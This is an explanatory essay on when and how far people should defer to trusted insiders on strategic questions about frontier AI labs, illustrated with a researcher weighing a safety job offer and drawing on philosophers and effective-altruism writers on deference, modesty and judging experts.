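# Deferring to trusted insiders on hard strategic questions, such as how to relate to frontier AI labs

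## What does it mean to defer to insiders, and why do people do it?

Deference means adopting another person's view on a question instead of keeping or forming one's own. Suppose a machine-learning researcher who fears that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is offered a safety job at a frontier lab. Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. She has read arguments that the lab makes the world safer and arguments that it speeds up a dangerous race, but she can't weigh them properly in the two weeks before the offer expires. So she asks a grantmaker, a researcher at the lab and the head of a small nonprofit, all of whom her friends respect. All three tell her to take the job, and she does.

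Her advisers are insiders, meaning that others treat their judgement as better informed because of their position, access or standing in a community. People rely on such judgement all the time, mostly without trouble, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice or a driver follows a mechanic's. But doctors have passed exams and have a long record of patients who did or didn't get better, and nobody keeps a comparable record for advice about AI companies. Whether the researcher acted sensibly depends on how she chose her advisers, what they knew and where they got their views, and she may not have looked into any of that.

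### Two kinds of deferring

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Deferring* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of deferring. In epistemic deferring, a person gives someone else's view more weight than their own because the other is better placed to know. In deferring to authority, a person goes along with a view because of a social contract, as when an employee follows a boss's instruction or a guest helping in the kitchen cuts the carrots the way the cook likes, even if the guest thinks another way is better. Deferring to authority lets groups act together. The programmers on a large software project will never all agree on the main design choices, so the work goes better if someone has the final say.

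The researcher defers epistemically if she follows her advisers because she thinks they know more. She would be deferring to authority if people in her circle had agreed to build one strong safety team at one lab and she joined it despite doubting the plan. In practice, people shift from one to the other without noticing. A boss usually knows more about what needs doing, so an employee who began by treating the boss's strategy as a working assumption can end up believing it. A junior person may also adopt a high-status person's opinion to win acceptance and describe this, even privately, as learning from someone wiser.

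Cotton-Barratt thinks effective altruists are too wary of open authority. If leaders won't ask people to follow a plan they disagree with, he argues, the group will coordinate through pressure to hold the same beliefs, which works less well and does more damage to people's thinking. For example, if leaders ask members not to attack a certain lab in public this year for the sake of a joint strategy, members can accept or refuse and still keep their own opinion of the lab. Keeping that opinion is much harder when there is a general sense that sensible people don't think badly of the lab.

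Deference also differs from modesty, which here means moving one's opinion towards the average of everyone else's. The note *Epistemic deference* observes that a deferential person can pick a single adviser and follow them even when most people disagree.

### Keeping track of what is one's own

Two terms help people notice when they are deferring. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, without counting other people's views as evidence, and their all-things-considered view is what they believe after counting those views too. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the first term to 2008, when a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias complained that the idea had no name and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed this one. In 2017, Gregory Lewis made the same distinction using the terms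 "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

Suppose the researcher's independent impression, based only on the arguments, is that her joining the lab has a 40 per cent chance of doing more good than harm. Her three advisers each put the chance at about 90 per cent. She takes their confidence into account and arrives at an all-things-considered view of 65 per cent. She can act on the 65 and still tell the next person who asks that her own reading of the arguments came to 40. If she passes on only the 65, that person may also ask the same three advisers and count their opinions twice.

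She deferred partially by moving from 40 to 65, and would have deferred fully if she had adopted the 90. In Cotton-Barratt's own example, someone is choosing between two jobs, and their friends and family prefer the one that person likes less. This might change the person's decision if it was close, but not if they had a clear favorite.

It can be hard to separate one's own evidence from other people's. The forum entry cites the economist Robin Hanson, who worried that it was unclear whether a fact someone looked up in an encyclopedia last week belongs to their impression or to their borrowed beliefs. A workable rule for the researcher is to count an adviser's argument towards her impression once she has checked it, but not the mere fact that the adviser said yes.

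People often don't notice that they are deferring. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a forum essay from November 2025, lists some signs: a person ties an idea to whoever holds it, can't recall the arguments for it or say what would change their mind, or feels nervous about saying the opposite. Its author has mentored many newcomers to AI safety and has watched them go round workshops asking "established experts" what matters and what to work on. The author tried to show them that they were adopting a consensus rather than forming their own views, but never really found out how.

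### The communities and their insiders

Most of the examples here come from three overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It formed around causes such as malaria nets, and the dangers of AI are now among its main concerns. The rationalist forums are LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning well, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from causing disaster, and much of it grew out of the other two.

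The field has few large funders. The main one associated with effective altruism is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, put its spending on "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. (Transformer is a news publication that Coefficient Giving funds.) Organisations in the field include MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, METR, which tests what frontier models can do, and the research nonprofits Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

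The people who run these bodies make up much of the insider class, along with grantmakers, safety staff at the labs and the best-known writers on the forums. Many of them know one another well. Transformer wrote that it was hard to imagine a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier lab. Some funders also have personal and financial ties to the labs. Standing depends partly on being known. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must win "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

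A person can be an insider in the community without being one at the lab. The grantmaker in the example may hear a lot about the company over dinner but have seen none of its internal documents, while the lab's own researcher has seen some. When both give the same advice, people can easily assume, mistakenly, that they have the same kind of knowledge.

### What people defer about

The strategic questions about labs come down to a short list.

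- **Whether to work at one, and in which job.** 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which its staff substantially revised in August 2024, gives the answer "it's complicated". It counts some jobs in safety research, policy and security among the most valuable anywhere. It advises readers to avoid most of the others, from building more powerful models to sales, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to be enthusiastic about helping it succeed.
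- **Whether to fund them,** by investing in the companies or by paying for work that helps them.
- **Whether to criticise them in public.** Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, took up this worry among others in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). So many safety-minded people now work at Anthropic, he acknowledged, that this may affect people's willingness to speak out against it, and his own move could signal more approval than he feels.
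- **Whether to believe their commitments,** such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the published policy on which safeguards it ties to which levels of AI capability.
- **Whether to campaign for a slowdown.** Carlsmith thinks some restraint on frontier development is extremely important, but he doesn't want safety people to work on that alone.

The answers to these questions depend on one another. Someone who concludes that a lab won't keep its promises has less reason to join it and more reason to criticise it, so an insider's opinion on one question tends to affect people's answers to the others.

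All of these questions are hard, partly because the world is slow to correct a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training, began as a way to make models do what people want. 80,000 Hours notes that the technique is widely regarded as alignment work but has arguably also sped up the whole field. People still disagree about which alignment research lowered the risk and which raised it. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did much to push AI capabilities forward over the past decade and helped the three leading companies race ahead in the name of safety. If so, anyone who advised young researchers to join a lab ten years ago gave bad advice and is only now finding out. Even the direction of some effects is uncertain. Slower progress today could lead to faster and more dangerous progress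 later if the world's stock of computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Carlsmith compares the AI industry with Anthropic to an imagined one without it. He feels worse about the one without it, but nobody can observe that world, and he writes that he is "less sure than I'd like to be" that the company does net good.

Much of the relevant evidence is also private. Lab staff work with unreleased models and see how decisions get made, while outsiders see what the company chooses to publish. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their publication rules from about 2022. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask an insider, but 80,000 Hours warns that even honest employees are selected for believing in the company's decisions.

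The questions also mix facts with morals. 80,000 Hours thinks it is usually, but not always, wrong to take a job whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI. Others hold that such work is never acceptable until there is a plan to make the technology safe. Carlsmith believes that a person can rightly do safety work inside an institution that does net harm. No measurement of the lab would settle this dispute. When the grantmaker tells the researcher to take the job, the advice combines an estimate of consequences with a view about when it is permissible to help with something dangerous, and she can't separate the two from the answer alone.

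### The case for deferring, and a complaint about it

Even so, the case for deferring is strong. Cotton-Barratt argues that for most questions we can find someone whose judgement would be better than ours if they had the facts we have. Deferring is therefore right to the extent that we want accuracy above all and are willing to make the effort to find that person and get their answer. *Tools for deferring gracefully* adds that time is limited. A person can start becoming an expert in one large question every month or year, and has to defer on all the others for now. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 essay that mostly lists downsides, grants at the outset that other people often know more and that specialisation and coordination are valuable.

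Some people also really do know more than others. Carlsmith spent most of his years at Open Philanthropy on a team that investigated how soon and how fast advanced AI might come and how dangerous it might be, and he often meets people in the field who wish they had as much time to think. His team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its reasoning and either accept it or find the mistake, even if they didn't trust its staff. The team knew that most readers wouldn't try, but hoped that some would at least spot-check the work, which takes much less effort than redoing it.

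But Cotton-Barratt restricts his recommendation of epistemic deference early on to fields with something like agreed measures of progress, such as a branch of chemistry. He says he is more confused about fields without them, such as choosing between causes. Lab strategy looks much more like the second group.

Joey Savoie (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, complained that people deeply involved in effective altruism still defer on questions such as which cause to work on and which career to choose. He compared two imaginary members. John has read one book, has a settled career and gives a tenth of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Savoie thinks John is right to defer. Sally led a university group, works full time for an effective altruist organisation and has done several hundred hours of reading. She spends several dozen hours looking into unusual opportunities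 that most members don't know about, decides that the professional grantmakers must know better, and splits her donation evenly between their funds. Savoie considers this a loss because Sally could have been a grantmaker herself, and because the choice between funds depends on values more than John's choice does.

His remedy is for people to defer less as they learn more. Newcomers can defer on which charities are best, though even they might check whether GiveWell is the best evaluator. After a year or two, members should look into the choice of cause, and after years of full-time work, into the biggest weaknesses of the movement's views. He wants them to do this by reading the original arguments and their best critics, since asking the leader of their local group would be deferring again.

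Savoie's evidence was his own conversations, and the people who replied couldn't prove much either. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked what Savoie was comparing effective altruists with, since other groups might defer just as much without saying so. Another commenter answered that the fair comparison was with the standards effective altruists claim to follow. Kokotajlo agreed, adding that deference frustrated him most on subjects he knew well, such as when advanced AI will arrive. Stefan Schubert argued that many members defer too little, because people overrate their own beliefs and should give other people's the same weight. Asked for examples, he said he couldn't demonstrate any, since whether someone deferred too little depends on whether the consensus was right. Savoie's own examples also depended on who was right. He named two ventures that seemed to him enormously valuable and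 that experienced people had advised against: his own Charity Entrepreneurship and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt five months later.

The disagreement about how much to defer rests on another about who should defer. Savoie wants experienced members of the community to defer least. Schubert's impression was that professionals at the largest organisations defer more than the rest of the community and come closer to the right amount. On Savoie's view, the researcher with the job offer should have spent some of her two weeks on the lab's best critics before asking anyone, whereas Schubert's view treats her own reading of the arguments as one opinion among four.

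## When is it rational to put another person's judgement above your own?

Savoie's advice to read a lab's best critics before asking anyone depends on the researcher being able to tell good criticism from bad. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that on many subjects people can't do this, and that their beliefs get worse if they insist on trying. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalled because the carburettor needed rebuilding and that relativity physics is correct, all without evidence of his own. He had struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus and suspected he could never follow the evidence for relativity, however long he worked at it.

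Hardwig instead had good reason to think that someone else had good reasons. If A has investigated a claim, and B has good reason to believe that A has, then B can rationally believe the claim too. This holds even if B couldn't carry out the investigation, judge its quality or understand its results. Hardwig denied that B thereby has evidence for the claim itself. The case for the claim gets no stronger when B hears about A's work, and a chain of people citing one another has to end with someone who holds the evidence.

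Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, from a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concluded that a patient shouldn't make his own diagnosis, even after reading a little about the problem. The patient can raise objections, but the doctor has to judge whether they are any good. Hardwig allowed exceptions where the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, is covering for colleagues or has given in to pressure from others in the field. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments themselves and detect the bias. Where experts disagree and there is no way to rank them, he thought a layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible,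 admit to choosing on nonrational grounds.

The researcher with the job offer is closer to these exceptions than to the patient. One of her advisers works for the lab, and well-informed people disagree about whether she should join it. Hardwig also trusted expert opinion only where long inquiry is both necessary and effective for finding the answer. That is plausible for cardiology, but nobody has shown it for the effects of joining an AI company. His argument establishes that she can defer rationally, but not how far she should defer.

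### How much one adviser should move you

Probability theory has a rule for this, which uses odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80 per cent chance that the claim is true.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the researcher gives the claim before hearing from an adviser, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the adviser's answer if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

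Suppose a researcher starts at even odds on whether joining the lab would do more good than harm, and an insider who is right 80 per cent of the time on such questions tells her that it would. An insider that reliable says yes in 80 per cent of cases where yes is correct and 20 per cent of cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80/20, or 4, so her odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent.

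Now suppose that, before talking to the insider, she had read the arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. Her readings of such arguments are right 65 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio for her conclusion is 35/65, or about 0.54. Multiplying 4 by 0.54 gives odds of about 2.15 to 1, which brings her back to about 68 per cent.

The hard part of this calculation is getting the inputs right. If nine in ten jobs of this kind do harm, she should start with odds of 1 to 9 that the job is good, and the same insider's yes raises them only to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. It also matters how freely an adviser says yes. If a grantmaker recommends 90 per cent of the good offers and 60 per cent of the bad ones, his yes has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises her probability from 50 per cent to 60. His no is rarer and much more informative. It lowers her probability from 50 per cent to 20,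 because he turns down only 10 per cent of the good offers but 40 per cent of the bad ones.

She can multiply the two ratios only if her mistakes and the insider's are unrelated. If she learned the arguments from the insider, her agreement adds little. Agreement among several advisers also adds little if they all got their view from one person.

### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

Some philosophers think that she shouldn't have made the second multiplication. On their view, called preemption, an authority's judgement replaces a person's own reasons, so the researcher should stay at 80 per cent. Joseph Raz developed the idea for legal and political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) traces preemption to an argument from track records. The argument is that if someone reliably does better than you, you will be right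 most often by adopting their answer, and mixing in your own reasons risks lowering your accuracy.

The researcher's case shows how strong this argument is. Over 100 questions like hers, with the reliabilities given above, she and the insider are both right on 52 and both wrong on 7. The insider alone is right on 28, and she alone on 13. If she always follows the insider, she gets 80 right. If she weighs both opinions correctly, she also gets 80 right, because the insider is right in 28 of their 41 disagreements and so she sides with the insider every time. But if she overrates herself and thinks she is right 85 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives a 41 per cent chance that the answer is yes when the insider says yes and she says no. She then sides with herself in every disagreement and gets only 65 right. People who are bad at judging their own reliability may do better by always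 following the expert.

The case for weighing is that a person needs to know how confident to be as well as which answer to pick. When the researcher and the insider agree, there is an 88 per cent chance that they are right, and when they disagree, there is a 68 per cent chance that the insider is right. Under preemption, she would be 80 per cent confident in the insider's answer in both cases. If she already has a good job and should leave it only when she is at least 75 per cent sure, preemption would make her leave on the insider's advice even when she disagrees with it and ought to stay.

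Lange lists three objections that philosophers have made to preemption:

- Authorities make mistakes and may not have considered every reason that a non-expert has.
- Jennifer Lackey argues that preemption can trap people in a community with bad authorities whom it has taught them to trust, since they have set aside the reasons that might have made them suspicious.
- Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, among others, object to cutting people off from their own grounds for belief, which can leave them worse placed than before.

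These critics would let an authority's word count heavily, as one reason among others.

Lange sides with them but still makes deference the default. He would have a person defer to an AI system with a proven advantage unless the question falls outside the system's validated area, the system shows signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. At least two of these exceptions will usually apply to human advisers on lab strategy, because nobody has validated anyone's judgement on whether joining a lab does good, and an equally qualified person who disagrees is easy to find. Preemption works best when the adviser has a proven record and has already considered your reasons. The researcher doesn't yet know that either is true of the people she asked.

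### What complete trust would require

She might want to go further and let the insider's opinion settle what she does. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) worked out what she would have to think of the insider for that to make sense. Their test is whether, for any decision she might face, she would expect to do at least as well by using the insider's probabilities as by using her own. She would still rely on her own view of how good or bad each outcome would be.

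They proved that she passes this test exactly when she meets a condition they call Total Trust. The condition concerns any quantity X that she is unsure about, such as how many people the lab's safety team will have next year, and any number t.

E_you(X | E_insider(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

In words, if she learns only that the insider's estimate of X is at least t, her own expectation of X must also be at least t. This must hold for every quantity X and every value of t. For example, if she learns only that the insider expects at least 40 people, she should expect at least 40 too. The same condition implies that if she learns only that the insider expects at most 40, she should expect at most 40.

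It can be rational to let an insider decide even if you wouldn't adopt the insider's estimates. *Local trust*, a post on LessWrong, describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75 per cent. If you had to choose whether to delegate before hearing her answer, you would still do better to let her decide.

For example, suppose Alice estimates the chance that an offer will do good. She says 10, 75 or 95 per cent equally often, and the offers turn out to do good 5, 70 and 99 per cent of the time respectively. An offer is worth taking only if that chance is above 72 per cent. Without Alice, you would put it at 58 per cent, the average of the three, and decline every offer. If you let Alice decide, she will accept the offers she rates at 75 per cent, which are slightly bad, and those she rates at 95, which are excellent, so you do better overall than if you declined everything.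 But if you have already heard her say 75, you should believe 70 and decline the offer.

Earlier principles for deferring to experts are either too strict or too weak. Under one of them, Reflection, you adopt whatever opinion the expert has. This fails when the expert isn't certain that she deserves deference. If you suppose that she is the expert to follow, you are certain of it and she isn't, so your opinions can't match hers.

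New Reflection, which Ned Hall and others proposed in the 1990s, tells you to adopt the opinion the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this principle permits deferring to people nobody should follow. In their example, one of two possibilities is true, and whichever it is, the expert gives it only a 20 per cent chance. If you give each 50 per cent, you satisfy New Reflection even though you know that she will lose every bet she makes between the two.

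Trusting someone on yes-or-no questions isn't enough to justify letting them decide for you either. Dorst and his colleagues found a counterexample to his earlier conjecture that it is enough if the trust extends to conditional questions ("if this happens, will that?"). In their example, a gamble pays 29 in one scenario, loses 3 in a second and loses 13 in a third. You trust an expert on every yes-or-no question about the scenarios, and she will recommend the gamble whatever her opinions turn out to be. Yet by your own probabilities, you expect to lose 0.26. Someone could therefore trust an insider on whether a lab will do various things and still be wrong to let the insider decide when the gains and losses differ a lot in size.

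Total Trust also amounts to expecting the other person's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own, under any reasonable way of scoring accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a more direct proof, using a score that covers all of a person's estimates together.

Hardly anyone deserves this much trust on everything. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. The researcher might trust the lab's employee completely on the size of the safety team but much less on whether a safety team at that lab makes the world safer. Her three advisers were all 90 per cent confident that it does. If she thinks such answers are right about 65 per cent of the time, and that these advisers never give a figure above 90 per cent, they fail the test on that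 question. Their answers are still evidence and should shift her view, but she shouldn't let the advisers decide for her.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

One adviser can be better placed than another because they have more information or because they are better at working out what the evidence supports. Hall called the first kind "database experts" and the second "analyst experts". The lab's employee may be a database expert, having seen plans and meetings that outsiders haven't. The grantmaker may have no more information than the researcher, but has spent years comparing arguments like these, and so may be an analyst expert.

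If the researcher asks the employee because he knows more, she should still give full weight to anything she knows that he doesn't, and combine it with what he tells her. If she asks the grantmaker because he reasons better, she should first tell him everything she has, including her doubts, and then ask what he thinks. If he understands her strongest objection and still disagrees, she has less reason to move back from 80 per cent towards 68 because of it, since his 80 already reflects it. If he never heard the objection, she should take it into account herself.

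An advantage in information can also disappear. According to the note *Epistemic deference*, a person who knew the full story, including the reasons behind other people's positions, would be an expert of sorts and wouldn't need to defer. If the employee can pass on the facts he relies on, the researcher can use them herself. Better reasoning is harder to pass on. Hardwig's layperson may hear all the expert's reasons and still not see why they are good.

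People can easily mistake access to information for good judgement, or the reverse. Reading a lab's internal documents doesn't make a person better at judging whether a race between AI companies is worth joining, and a gifted reasoner who hasn't seen the documents can only guess what they contain.

### Should a community trust its own members more than outsiders?

Often the researcher is deciding whether to defer to a whole community. People in AI safety hold views about AI and the labs that most economists, officials and voters don't share, so if she defers to the community, she also sides with it against most people outside it.

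Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that effective altruists and rationalists put their own judgement above other people's far too readily. He holds that in virtually all cases, a person's degree of belief should follow the balance of opinion among their peers (people equally well placed to judge) and superiors (people better placed). The person's own conviction should count for no more than any one peer's.

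His main argument is about symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After they share all their reasoning about a particular tree, Adam is 80 per cent sure it is an oak and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. Oliver knows only these two numbers about the tree. He should say 60 per cent, because over 10,000 such trees he would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by favouring either person's. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows about their abilities, so they should say 60 per cent too. If Adam favoured his own estimate because he had looked at the leaves, he would be counting them twice, since his 80 per cent already takes them into account.

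The gain is larger with more people. If their errors are unrelated, the average of 10 guesses is about three times as accurate as a single guess, and the average of 100 is ten times as accurate. This only works if people report the view they held before deferring, as Lewis recommends. When he disagrees with real experts, he would give his own view almost no weight, because their judgement is so much more accurate that his would add very little.

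The job offer shows how demanding this is. The researcher began at 40 per cent, her three advisers all said 90, and she settled on 65, which gives her own opinion as much weight as theirs combined. Weighting all four opinions equally would have put her at 77.5.

Averaging isn't always correct, though. Lewis also considers the case where Adam and Beatrice haven't talked and only hear each other's numbers, and there the right answer depends on what each of them looked at. If both started at even odds and examined different features of the tree, they should multiply their odds. Adam's 4 to 1 and Beatrice's 2 to 3 then combine to 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent.

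Lewis expects people to object that the experts are biased or have missed something. He asks in reply, "How are you better?" Economists may have ideological biases, but amateurs have them too and know less economics. A poor record of prediction counts against deferring to experts only if the person disagreeing with them has a better one. Even someone who discredits one group of experts may only have shown that people should defer to another. If someone has private evidence, he suggests forecasting what the experts would think if they knew about it, then publishing it to see whether they change their minds.

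It is hard to identify the experts on questions about labs. Lewis's rule is to find the people best placed to answer, believe them if they agree and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Economists, security specialists and machine-learning researchers all have some claim to be the relevant group, and the members of each group disagree with one another. One reply to Lewis separated his principle from the question of who counts as a peer. A community could accept the principle, decide that almost nobody outside it qualifies as a peer and carry on as before.

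### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this kind of modesty because it makes people discard what they know about themselves. On his reading, even someone who has studied common reasoning errors and practised avoiding them may use only the fact that they trust their own reasoning, which is also true of every crank. Probability theory requires people to use all their evidence, including detailed evidence about their own reliability. He adds that most people believe in God, so anyone who averages humanity's opinions should consider God's existence quite likely. When a defender of modesty responded to this with "just no", Yudkowsky replied that anyone who may say that about God may say it about other things too.

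Yudkowsky does defer to particular people after learning that he should. He once wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, the money and effort they have already spent. His colleague Anna Salamon wanted to find some volunteers and improvise. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Outsiders would have backed Yudkowsky, who had the more impressive record of teaching rationality at the time. He concluded that Salamon was about as good as he was at judging which of two people is thinking more clearly, and he became slow to disagree with her, especially once she had heard his reasons.

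His approach gives a lot of freedom to anyone who is sure they are being careful. He warns in *Living in an inadequate world* that sloppy people will always find a reason to dismiss the physicists as part of a broken system, whether or not the system is broken. Lewis similarly notes that most cranks have a story about why the mainstream won't listen.

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Lewis gives extra weight to people who are better placed to judge, and Yudkowsky tries to assess his own failures as evenly as other people's. But Yudkowsky thinks a person may rely on evidence of their own reliability that outsiders would not accept, and Lewis disagrees. In a community with no public record of its predictions about labs, relying on such evidence amounts to members trusting their own sense that they and their friends think clearly. Lewis is right that people in other communities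 have the same sense about themselves.

### What a lasting disagreement means

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that bears on this dispute. It concerns two people who start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge that they both update correctly, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. These two people can't disagree if their disagreement is also common knowledge.

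Two rational people who start from the same priors can still have different opinions for a while. Suppose Jack has checked the weather forecast and Jill hasn't. She knows that his estimate of the chance of rain has probably changed, but she can't tell in which direction, so she keeps hers. When she sees him pick up an umbrella, she raises her estimate. If two people know each other's opinions and still disagree, the disagreement therefore can't come only from one of them knowing more. They must have started from different priors, made mistakes, or doubted each other's rationality.

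This undercuts a common defence of trusting one's own community, which is that outsiders who disagree can be ignored because they haven't studied the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who disagree about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Even if Zuckerberg hasn't studied the arguments, under Aumann's conditions Yudkowsky's confidence alone would shift his view. The fact that it hasn't is evidence too, and it is stronger evidence the more expert Yudkowsky is. Similarly, Trammell argues, Sikh scholars know the arguments about Sikhism better than most people but still shouldn't dismiss everybody else for not having read them.

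Real people rarely meet Aumann's strict conditions. Yudkowsky also notes that ideal reasoners would converge simply by following the evidence, without trying to agree, so the theorem doesn't justify moving towards someone's view just to reach agreement. Still, a community member who says of outsiders that "they just don't know the arguments" should explain why those outsiders don't take the community's confidence as a reason to change their minds.

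### Trammell's rule

Trammell used to think that effective altruists should defer to one another no more than to anybody else on disputed questions. He changed his mind partly because the community seemed to have been early on Covid and AI progress. He now thinks we should start from what an outsider would guess at a quick look, then adjust according to how the group came to its unusual view. Under his rule, we should move towards the group if its members started out with ordinary opinions and changed them after learning something, and away from it, towards everyone else, if their opinions were unusual from the start.

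He illustrates it with a population in which half the people are sceptics, who initially give an event a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who initially give it 1/2. Everyone knows that one woman has researched the question. Her research had a 1 in 10 chance of justifying an increase of 1/6 in her probability, a 1 in 10 chance of justifying an equal decrease and an 8 in 10 chance of finding nothing useful. She now gives the event a probability of 1/2.

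An outsider can't tell whether the insider is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who didn't. The enthusiast is eight times as likely, so there is a 1 in 9 chance that outsiders should raise their estimates by 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. They therefore raise them by 1/54, or about 2 percentage points, which puts the sceptics among them at about 35 per cent and the enthusiasts at about 52 per cent.

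How far you should move towards her opinion depends on what you know about how she came to it. Someone who knows that she started as a sceptic can infer that she found something in her research, and should move up by the full 1/6, to 1/2 or 2/3. A friend who knows that she was always an enthusiast should not move at all.

Members of a community often have this kind of knowledge about each other. Trammell, for instance, thinks effective altruists give low estimates of the risk that climate change ends civilisation because they have thought harder about such risks. He is more hesitant about their belief that AI could cause explosive economic growth. Investors have strong reasons to find out why people believe this, so if the believers simply know more, we need to explain why investors haven't caught up. Investors may not have thought the question worth investigating.

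One reader objected that effective altruists had always been more open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and that events had since proved them right, so people should defer to them even where they were unusual from the start. Trammell answered that outsiders can see this record too, so effective altruists need some further reason to think that outsiders give it too little weight. Another reader asked about values, since longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority, depends on caring equally about people whenever they live, and many effective altruists held that principle before they learned anything from the community. Trammell guessed that values behave more like beliefs than like preferences, so most people's rejection of this principle is at least some evidence against longtermism. The first reader also disputed that people should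 act on beliefs adjusted for others' opinions at all.

He conceded that the rule is hard to apply and expected readers to disagree with his own attempts. A community's members usually know best how its view developed, but they have a motive to remember that development as learning. A community can also grow by attracting people who already agreed with it, and its members may mistake this for persuasion.

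The researcher can at least use the rule to ask whether the grantmaker has changed his mind about labs, and why. If he once thought that safety people should stay away from labs and changed his mind after seeing what a safety team got done, his yes should count for more than a yes from someone who had always liked the company. She should also ask what else changed around that time, since moving into an office full of lab employees can change a person's mind too.

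## How can a non-expert tell whose judgement on AI strategy is good?

The researcher with the job offer could work out how much weight to give an insider's judgement if she knew how often he was right (say, 80 per cent of the time). Nobody can tell her that, so she has to estimate it from what she can find out about him.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. He separates being an expert from being known as one. In his main sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and leading people's views on it but may be wrong about the main question. Many people in AI safety are experts on labs in this weaker sense. They know the arguments for and against working at one, but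 they reach opposite conclusions, so some of them must be wrong.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The researcher can try each of them on the question behind her decision, which is whether a safety-minded company reduces AI risk by building frontier models.

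### Arguments, credentials and interests

Supporters of a safety-focused frontier lab argue that it can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, show rivals that safeguards are affordable and advise governments from experience. Critics argue that it adds a competitor to the AI race and makes the race look respectable.

Goldman thinks a novice can rarely settle a dispute like this by judging the arguments directly, because she can't tell whether the premises are true. She may not understand them, or she may understand them but have no way to check them, as with many claims about labs. "Rivals would have moved just as fast without this company" contains no technical terms, but she can't find out whether it is true. Her advisers can't either, whereas a doctor can usually check what a patient can't.

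A non-expert can learn something from how experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any in return, the first probably knows more. Goldman thinks Hardwig overlooked that a novice can have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better without sharing either expert's reasons. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

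Both camps in the dispute over how to relate to AI labs have heard each other's arguments for years and have replies ready, so a debate rarely leaves one side without an answer. But the researcher can put the critics' best objection to each of her advisers. If one of them has never heard it, that is some evidence that he didn't form his view carefully.

Goldman argues that agreement among experts helps a non-expert only if each expert might have caught the others' mistakes. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general. In any case, experts don't agree about AI strategy.

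Academic credentials certify that someone has mastered the methods and facts that examiners agree are fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that an adviser understands machine learning, but no examiner could certify them in lab strategy, because that subject has no agreed methods or facts to master. The nearest equivalents are a grant, a fellowship or a job at a respected safety organisation, which show that a funder or employer liked how they think.

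Goldman believes such appraisals can deserve trust if the chain of people vouching for one another starts with a few experts whose expertise a novice can confirm from their results. The novice can then extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. This works for surgeons, but for advice about labs, nobody has confirmed the judgement of the person at the start of the chain. Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but much less expertise than these implied.

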